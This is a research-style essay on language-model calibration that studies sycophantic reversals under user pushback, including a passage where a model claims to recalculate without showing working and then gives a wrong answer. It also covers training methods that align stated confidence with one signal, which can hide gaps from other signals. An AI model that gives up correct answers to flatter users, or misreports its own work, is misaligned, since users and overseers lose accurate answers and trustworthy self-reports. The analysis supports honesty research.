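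A user who names a year provides more information. Suppose the speaker had given 1931 a credence of 0.90, 1933 a credence of 0.04 and all other years combined 0.06. Suppose also that users say "1933" 40% of the time when it is the right year and 2% of the time when it isn't. The weights are then 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 for 1931, 0.04 × 0.40 = 0.016 for 1933 and 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.0012 for the rest. Dividing each by their sum gives credences of 0.51, 0.45 and 0.03, so the honest reply is close to "It could be either".

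The speaker's initial credence matters as much as the objection. Had it been 0.60, the first objection would have lowered it to 0.27. This is one reason not to treat every reversal near a model's tipping point as weakness, although the very large effects Huang and Zhang found there could also include a good deal of mere deference.

A benchmark's objection also differs from a real user's because experimenters send the same objection to every answer. Within the experiment it therefore carries no information, but the model can't know that. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that we should judge an update by the support available when the model made it, rather than by whether the new answer turned out to be right. They use Bayes' rule as a standard for warranted updates without assuming that models follow it. *BASIL* (2025) applies a Bayesian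 standard to stated probabilities, comparing how far they move when the user holds a belief with how far they move when an unnamed third party holds it.

By this standard, Qwen2.5-7B reacted far too strongly to an empty objection. Giving up 60% of its correct answers would make sense only if it had very low confidence in most of them or if objections were highly reliable. It also reacted almost as strongly when the user only expressed doubt as when the user proposed a specific alternative, although a specific alternative should usually have a larger effect.

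### Capitulation, updating and noise

When a model gives up a correct answer, it may be stating something its own confidence signals indicate is wrong, which looks like dishonesty. It may instead be revising its view because of what the user said or drifting to another answer for no good reason, and neither of these looks dishonest.

Shapira and colleagues argue for revision. They gave four recent models exam questions with a claim that a particular answer was correct, and varied the claim's stated source. The models followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools more often than users, and followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When a user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their minds usually sided with the source. A speaker who takes testimony seriously would behave this way, even if that speaker gave too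 much weight to unsupported claims.

The researchers also told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, which is some evidence that the effect doesn't come from trying to please the user. But both prompts said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which could have discouraged flattery.

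Deference and useful updating partly depend on the same weights. When Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users' unsupported claims in two small open models, the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, in a test where half the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions came from credible sources, the models adopted them 27% and 98% of the time. Much of the difference between the two models comes from Opus 5's general reluctance to change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore scores abandoning a right answer when the user adds no information separately from correcting a wrong one when the user supplies evidence.

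The case for noise is strongest for empty objections. Tran says that the resulting changes look more like added randomness than an update, since they went in both directions. The imbalance (71 right answers lost and 12 wrong ones repaired) is consistent with that view. A trivia question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that merely moves away from its first answer will usually land on a wrong one. The suppression that Chen and colleagues describe would have the same effect, because it makes the original answer less likely without favoring a particular replacement. The changes needn't be random in the strict sense, since Tran's models always chose the most probable next token and the same conversation should normally give the same reversal.

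To see how such changes affect accuracy, Aamir and Bin Adil compared how often pushback turned right answers wrong (the flip rate) with how often it turned wrong answers right (the recovery rate).

| Model | Flip rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.1% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 33.3% |

Their conclusion that pushback is roughly neutral once models reach 7 or 8 billion parameters holds only for a model that is right about half the time. If the 14B model starts with 80% of its answers right, it loses 0.80 × 15.1 = 12.1 points of accuracy and regains 0.20 × 22.9 = 4.6. Its gains and losses balance when it starts with about 60% right.

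Capitulation is easiest to establish when we can see whether the model did any work. In an arithmetic test where Huang and Zhang knew the right answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation, and at least 85% of those replies ended in favor of the correct answer. When faced with one opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no calculation. In one example, it said it was recalculating, but showed no working and gave a new, wrong value. Whatever the model's confidence was, saying this is a problem because it gives the user a reason to trust the new answer, but the reply shows no recalculation to support that trust.

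For reversals without such a giveaway, the general tests for overclaiming still apply, so the model must have been able to use the signal that its words contradict. P(True) may not meet this requirement, because Qwen2.5-7B may have rejected its new answers only when Tran asked whether they were true. The low P(True) values show only that one more question could have led to a better reply.

### "You're right, I apologise"

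The apology asserts without hedging that the user is correct and the first answer was a mistake. On the faithfulness view, the model should be confident in 1933 when it apologizes. If P(True) for 1933 is 0.15, the apology overstates the model's confidence by about 85 percentage points. Sampling consistency could support the opposite conclusion. If engineers resample the second reply with the objection still in the conversation, and 19 of 20 replies say 1933, the apology matches the signal closely. If they resample the original question without the objection, the model may say 1931 nearly every time. Defenders of the faithfulness view therefore have to say whether a model's uncertainty includes the effect of the user's last message. A speaker's current credence normally would include it, but by that standard a model that gives in completely and consistently is perfectly faithful.

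Under the accuracy view, a model's honesty depends on how often users are right when it says they are. An assistant that concedes to every objection will be badly miscalibrated unless its users are nearly always correct. Under the negligence standard of Evans and colleagues, what similar systems would have said also matters. The difference between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 suggests that systems of that generation could hold firm against unsupported claims. However, the steadier model shouldn't be the benchmark for everything, because it also ignored most of the good corrections.

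The apology can do a listener more harm than the original error would have. The user started with a hunch about 1933 and now seems to have a second opinion supporting it, but the model has only repeated the hunch. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a related problem. If an AI picks examples to fit a user's hypothesis, and the user treats them as independent evidence, even a perfectly rational user becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. On the listener view, "You're right" is misleading whenever the user can't tell that the agreement came from their own message.

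A hedge added after pushback is often the better reply. The calibrated speaker whose credence fell from 0.90 to 0.69 should say something like "I still think it was 1931, but I'm less sure". *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) sensibly counts a move from a correct answer to "uncertain" separately from a move to the user's wrong answer, since answering "uncertain" doesn't endorse the user's belief. It still records the move to "uncertain" as a failure to maintain a correct judgment, which is fair when the model has no reason to doubt its answer.

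Under the faithfulness view, the hedge would count as honest only if the internal signal had fallen too. If that signal were still 0.90, "I'm about 70% sure" would understate the model's confidence by 20 points. Under the accuracy view, the same words could count as honest, because answers that real users dispute are wrong more often than answers they let pass. A model that never lowered its confidence after an objection would be overconfident about the disputed answers.

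Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell by 0.10 when the user asked again and by the same amount when the user agreed, so the drop isn't a response to doubt about the answer. This shows that a hedge that follows an objection need not have been caused by the objection. The drop isn't common to all models, since Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four kinds of message.

A hedge can also lead the user to count their own objection twice, though the problem is milder. If the model's confidence in 1931 drops to 70% only because the user objected, the user shouldn't treat the drop as further reason to doubt that date. The model can prevent this double-counting by saying where its doubt comes from: "I'd still say 1931. I haven't found anything new, but you may know something I don't. Do you have a source for 1933?"

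## Training stated confidence toward one signal

Developers can train a model to state the value of a chosen signal. The choice matters because the signals give different values for the same answer. A model could learn to state how often such answers are right, how often it would repeat the answer, or what a probe reads from its hidden states.

### Accuracy as the target

Many reasoning models learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from this reward. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

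$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the probability that it is right. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence carries no penalty, but it also earns no reward.

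The proof doesn't cover every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would get an average reward of −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would get 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed.

| Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on six other question sets |
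|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness probably stated close to 100% confidence every time, since at 63% accuracy that would produce an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5.

RLCR doesn't always improve discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied it to Qwen3 8B and found ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the numbers a model outputs, and before training, fewer than 5% of the model's responses had a confidence below 0.5. If a model writes its most common number 98% of the time, the paper's bound limits the total training gradient on its choice of number to 4% of the difference in expected reward between the best and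 worst numbers. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues got better results by first fine-tuning the model on examples spread evenly across confidence levels.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* trains a model's confidence to match its accuracy in two stages. Its method, EliCal, first trains the model to predict sampling consistency on about 568,000 questions, which requires no answer key. It then trains the model to predict accuracy from a small number of questions with marked answers. Both stages minimize the squared difference between the predicted score and the target. With 1,000 marked questions, the average AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.84, compared with 0.73 without the first stage. With both stages and every question marked, it was 0.86.

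EliCal computes its score with a linear output and a small set of weights added to the model, rather than taking it from the model's words. Its result therefore shows that the model's internal states can support a good score, but doesn't show that the model can express that score in words.

### Sampling consistency as the target

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to choose hedges that match how consistently they answer. They drew ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and measured how many of the other answers contradicted each one. They then added a hedge to fit, based on research into how people interpret such phrases. For example, "likely" covered a consistency of 0.55 to 0.70. Finally, they fine-tuned the model to make its own hedged answers as probable as possible:

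$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\log q_\theta(f(y) \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer sampled from the original model, $f(y)$ is the same answer with its hedge, and $q_\theta$ is the model in training. Each answer appears in the training data about as often as the original model gives it, so training should change the hedges but not the distribution of answers. However, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points in the largest model.

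Across three models, training raised the average faithfulness score (cMFG) from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79 when the hedges were part of the sentence. A model that expressed 50% confidence in every answer could score 0.75, but the trained models varied their hedges. One wrote that Woody Allen was "very likely" the director of *Anything Else*. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that the director was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. That hedge may be faithful to a consistency of 0.25, but the reply is an odd way to answer a question that asks for a name.

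*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, April 2026) reports a preregistered attempt that failed. Cacioli sampled ten answers per question from Gemma 3 4B and used the number of correct ones to set a confidence label from 5% to 95%. The plan kept only questions on which the most common answer was right. Nearly all the remaining labels were 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. After fine-tuning, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

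Cacioli then departed from the plan by dropping the filter and training on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, but accuracy fell again, to 49.7%. After this training, the model almost always gave its confidence as "5%" or "95%". It was right on 22.3% of the answers it gave 5% and 77.1% of those it gave 95%, so its stated confidence was about 17 points too low in the first case and 18 points too high in the second.

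Cacioli describes both labels as self-consistency, but only the failed experiment trained toward it. That experiment kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so the share of correct samples was also the share that agreed on that answer. The successful experiment had no such filter and trained toward accuracy. Under its labels, a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times was perfectly consistent but got a label of 5%. The failure doesn't show that consistency is a bad target, because the filter left too little variety in the labels to test it.

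### A probe as the target

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, used a probe to write the training labels. The probe read the hidden state between a model's reasoning and its answer, and predicted whether the answer was right. For each sampled answer, the researchers replaced the model's stated number with the probe's:

$$s' = \text{round}\left(100\,\sigma(w \cdot h + b)\right)$$

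They also changed any confidence number in the reasoning and discarded examples whose wording no longer fit. They then fine-tuned a base model from the same family to reproduce the edited text. For Qwen3 14B, they gave extra weight to the final number. The trained model needs no probe when it answers.

The researchers repeated the procedure with other labels, which makes this the most direct comparison of the three targets. These are the results for Qwen3 14B:

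| Confidence label used in training | ECE, familiar question set | ECE, three other sets | AUROC, three other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Accuracy over sampled answers | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

Training toward the probe gave better calibration than training toward accuracy, even though the accuracy labels were closer to the model's real success rate on each question. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's labels are easier to learn because they depend on information in the model's hidden states. A model may be able to reproduce other variation in accuracy only by memorizing it for each question. In support of this, labels that combined the probe's ranking of the training examples with the accuracy labels' values reduced ECE on the other sets to 0.145, while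 labels with the accuracy ranking and the probe's values left it at 0.233.

The probe is much better at identifying which questions a model can answer than which of its answers to one question is right. Its AUROC among answers to the same question was only 0.65 for Qwen. The researchers therefore also tried labeling every answer to a question with the probe's average for that question, which reduced ECE on the other sets further, to 0.099. A model trained this way would learn to state the same confidence whether it says 1931 in one conversation or 1933 in another. "I'm 60% sure" would then describe how well the model does on the question rather than how strongly it favors that year.

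### The masking argument

Let $v$ be stated confidence, $T$ the training target and $S$ some other signal. The gap between $v$ and $S$ has two parts:

$$v - S = (v - T) + (T - S)$$

Training makes $v$ equal to $T$, which removes the first part of the gap. If $T$ and $S$ don't change, the remaining gap is $T - S$. $T$ and $S$ still differ as much as before, but comparing $v$ with $T$ no longer reveals that difference.

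Suppose a model writes "1931. I'm 95% sure." Answers of this kind are right 60% of the time, the model gives the same answer in 90% of samples, and a probe puts its confidence at 40%. Developers then train the model to state confidence that matches its accuracy, and it now writes "60%".

| Compared with | Gap before training (states 0.95) | Gap after training (states 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, the target (0.60) | +0.35 | 0 |
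| Sampling consistency (0.90) | +0.05 | −0.30 |
| Probe (0.40) | +0.55 | +0.20 |

The user now gets a more reliable number. But if we treat consistency as the model's confidence, training replaced a nearly faithful report with a 30-point understatement. Training did not change the 50-point gap between consistency and the probe. A developer who published only the first row could suggest that the model now reports its own uncertainty, when the evidence shows only that it states its success rate.

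The argument applies to any training target, including a listener's belief, as in LACIE and linguistic calibration. It is an objection to treating success on the trained comparison as evidence about the other comparisons, not to training for reliable numbers.

Training also makes $v$ less useful as evidence about $T$. If a model's stated confidence and a probe's output are both 0.40, and neither was fitted to the other, their agreement gives some reason to trust both. Once the model has learned to copy the probe, their agreement shows only that it copied well.

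Errors in the target then carry over into the model's stated confidence. Xi and colleagues also tested their procedure on multiple-choice questions, asking each with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still averaged 0.67 and the trained model also stated high confidence, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

This second worry is weaker when the target is accuracy. Training did not use the answers to new questions, so if the model remains calibrated on those questions, its confidence numbers carry information.

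### What trained confidence tracks

Xi and colleagues found that each trained model's stated confidence was closest to the signal that supplied its labels. On the quarter of answers where the original model's stated confidence most exceeded the probe's value, the model trained on the probe stayed within 0.16 of that value on average, while a model trained the same way on the original stated numbers was 0.59 away. On the 13.4% of questions where the probe's value was much higher than sampling consistency, consistency was 0.38 below the real accuracy, and the model trained on consistency reproduced this error. These results fit the masking argument, because training a model to match one signal did not remove its differences from the others.

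Training toward accuracy can be less straightforward. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. They compared the predictions with that probability and with a form of consistency, which is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads it evenly. The correlations for Qwen3.5 9B depended on how close the test questions were to the training questions:

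| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, similar to the training questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, on topics absent from training | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The same pattern appeared across models and question sets. The further a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions followed consistency rather than accuracy. On many medical questions where Qwen reliably chose a wrong option, its predicted accuracy was far too high.

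Yax and colleagues suggest that consistency is a property of the model's own state and so is available for any question, while accuracy has to be learned from experience with similar questions. Models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later. When the researchers read the prediction from the middle of the network instead of the end, the models still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy.

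If stated confidence behaves the same way, the model in the masking example might write "60%" about bridges like those in its training data and closer to "90%" about unfamiliar ones. A test on familiar bridges would then miss that the model's stated confidence differs from its consistency on those bridges and from its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. But these predictions came from a linear output added to the models, and the training left the models unable to answer questions, so it is still uncertain whether a model's stated confidence would shift in the same way.

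### Whether training changes the other signals

The masking argument assumes that $S$ does not change. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* gives some support for this. It used the same reward as RLCR. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and the share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

The researchers compared the model before and after training. Training changed the probabilities of the confidence digits but barely changed those of the words in the model's reasoning. The hidden states where the model writes its confidence also kept nearly the same geometry. The researchers conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had.

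If so, this is good news for the model's ability to report on itself, but it also makes masking more likely. Training that mainly changes how a model turns its internal state into a number probably leaves its answers largely unchanged, and therefore their consistency and token confidence too. This is an inference, because the researchers didn't measure either signal after training.

Some papers do report results for "token probability", but the term covers different tokens:

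| Source | Tokens measured | Independent of the trained number? |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | The answer | Yes, but they measured only the model trained without the Brier penalty |
| *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* | The confidence digit | No |
| Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | Two reserved tokens in the place of the number | No |

Fan and colleagues replace the written number with the probability of one reserved token relative to another, and train this directly toward correctness, because models tend to write only a few different numbers while a probability can take any value. But a well-calibrated result shows only that the trained output matches its target, not whether the model's token confidence in "1931" has changed. Damani and colleagues' measurement of the answer tokens could show this only if someone repeated it after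 RLCR training.

### Reasoning distillation

Training can also change stated and internal confidence without aiming at either. In reasoning distillation, a smaller model is trained on reasoning generated by a larger one. Gani and colleagues compared Qwen3 8B with a model built on the same base and trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model sounded more confident but had lower token confidence.

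The distilled model's faithfulness score against token confidence rose from 0.546 to 0.785 on a set of expert-level questions and from 0.586 to 0.793 on legal ones, even though the model appears to overclaim. Gani and colleagues explain that Qwen3 8B originally hedged heavily in its reasoning despite very high token confidence. Distillation moved decisiveness and token confidence toward each other. On the expert questions, the distilled model's reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.68 and a token confidence of 0.73.

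The explanation is arithmetically sound, since a gap can shrink when the lower value rises and the higher one falls. But it holds only if the two scales are comparable, and the researchers chose how to convert raw token scores to values between 0 and 1. The token score also covers all of the reasoning, including the hedges, rather than just the answer.

Even if we accept the scaling, the agreement is weak evidence of reliability. The distilled model answered only 6.3% of the expert questions correctly, so both measures were more than 60 points above its accuracy. Its faithfulness score against sampling consistency was 0.651.

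Other reasoning training had the opposite effect. The Llama model described earlier sounded less sure after training, while its token confidence rose slightly and its faithfulness fell. Developers therefore can't assume the other signals will stay fixed during training, or predict which way they will move.

### Whether one target could unite the signals

A defender of training can reply that the signals disagree because most of them are poor estimates of the same thing, and that training toward a good target would make them agree. There is some evidence for this. Xi and colleagues added up a model's stated confidence in several answers that couldn't all be right. The total exceeded 200% on 33.3% of questions before training and on 13.3% after it. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR reduced how often a model was highly confident in contradictory answers. A model whose stated confidences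 are more consistent with each other comes closer to meeting one condition for having a credence.

EliCal suggests that one target can build on another, since learning consistency first made accuracy much easier to learn. But the second training stage moved the final score away from consistency where consistency and accuracy disagreed. On one set of questions that require combining facts, sampling consistency had an AUROC of 0.55, while EliCal reached 0.82 with 1,000 marked questions.

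Even if a model's stated confidence and token confidence came from the same internal source, both could be inaccurate. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the hidden states that predicted both kinds of confidence in Gemma only weakly predicted whether its answer was right, with an AUROC of at most 0.59. Training both to follow those states more closely might make them agree without making them reliable.

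Full agreement may not be desirable. Suppose a model's evidence gives 1931 a 60% chance of being correct and 1933 a 40% chance. To bring its sampling consistency down to 0.60, the model would have to answer "1933" 40% of the time. It would then be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% if it always answered "1931". The reply is therefore more convincing for signals meant to estimate correctness, such as P(True) and correctness probes, than for consistency.

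### Leaving the model's words alone

Developers can also train a separate system to estimate confidence. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with the usual correctness reward. They also trained a small network, which they call a companion, to predict from the model's hidden states which of the same attempts were right, minimizing the squared error. The companion had no effect on the model's training.

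On five mathematics tests, the companion for Qwen3 8B had an average ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896. Stated confidence trained with RLCR had an average ECE of 0.105 and an AUROC of 0.857. The RLCR model was also 9.9 percentage points less accurate at mathematics, although Damani and colleagues found almost no loss in their own tests. Ni and colleagues suspect that learning answers and learning confidence interfere with each other when they share weights.

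A separate calibrator avoids masking because it doesn't change what the model says, so researchers can still compare the original stated confidence with every signal. But the model still overstates its confidence. On one competition test, it stated an average confidence of 0.956 but got only 43.0% of its answers right. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly improve the model's own stated confidence.

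A user who reads "I'm 95% sure" beside a calibrator's "43%" needs to know which to believe. A developer could remove the model's number and show only the calibrator's, labeled as an estimate from a separate system. The number would then be the developer's claim about the answer, and its honesty wouldn't depend on whether the model has a credence. Building such a calibrator requires access to the model's hidden states, so someone with access only to the model's text output couldn't do it.

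### Checks that would expose masking

To find out what training has done, researchers need at least one signal that training didn't use. They should measure that signal, stated confidence and the target on the same questions before and after training. In the masking example, a held-out test of sampling consistency would show the gap between stated confidence and consistency going from +0.05 to −0.30, and which of the two had changed. The held-out signal can't be the probability of the confidence digit, because training changes that directly.

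The results should include the spread of the gaps as well as their average. When Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among samples, the average gap after recalibration was almost zero, but the standard deviation was 0.114. Publishing only the average would hide many gaps of more than 10 points in both directions.

Researchers should also test questions unlike those used in training, especially ones on which the signals disagree. Common misconceptions are useful because a model may repeat the same wrong answer every time. Stated confidence should be low on these questions if it tracks accuracy in general, but it will be high if it reverts to tracking consistency, as the predictions did in experiments by Yax and colleagues. The target signal needs the same test. When Xi and colleagues applied their probe for factual questions to mathematics, it still ranked answers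 usefully, but its values no longer worked as probabilities.

Interventions on hidden states can show what the trained confidence number is based on. After training, researchers could repeat the test in which Kumaran and colleagues moved a hidden state from one answer to another, this time with two answers to the same question, one the model gives often and one it gives rarely. If the number changes with the inserted state, the model is using information about the particular answer. If it stays at 60%, the model may have learned only that it gets about 60% of questions about small bridges right.

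Kumaran found that stated confidence tracks commitment better than correctness, and argued that training needs to tie it more closely to correctness. A model trained this way might write "60%" and still commit to its answers as readily as when it wrote "95%". Researchers should therefore check the model's behavior in the same experiment. With known payoffs for right and wrong answers, they could see whether its decisions had changed along with its words, and whether altering the internal state still changed both.
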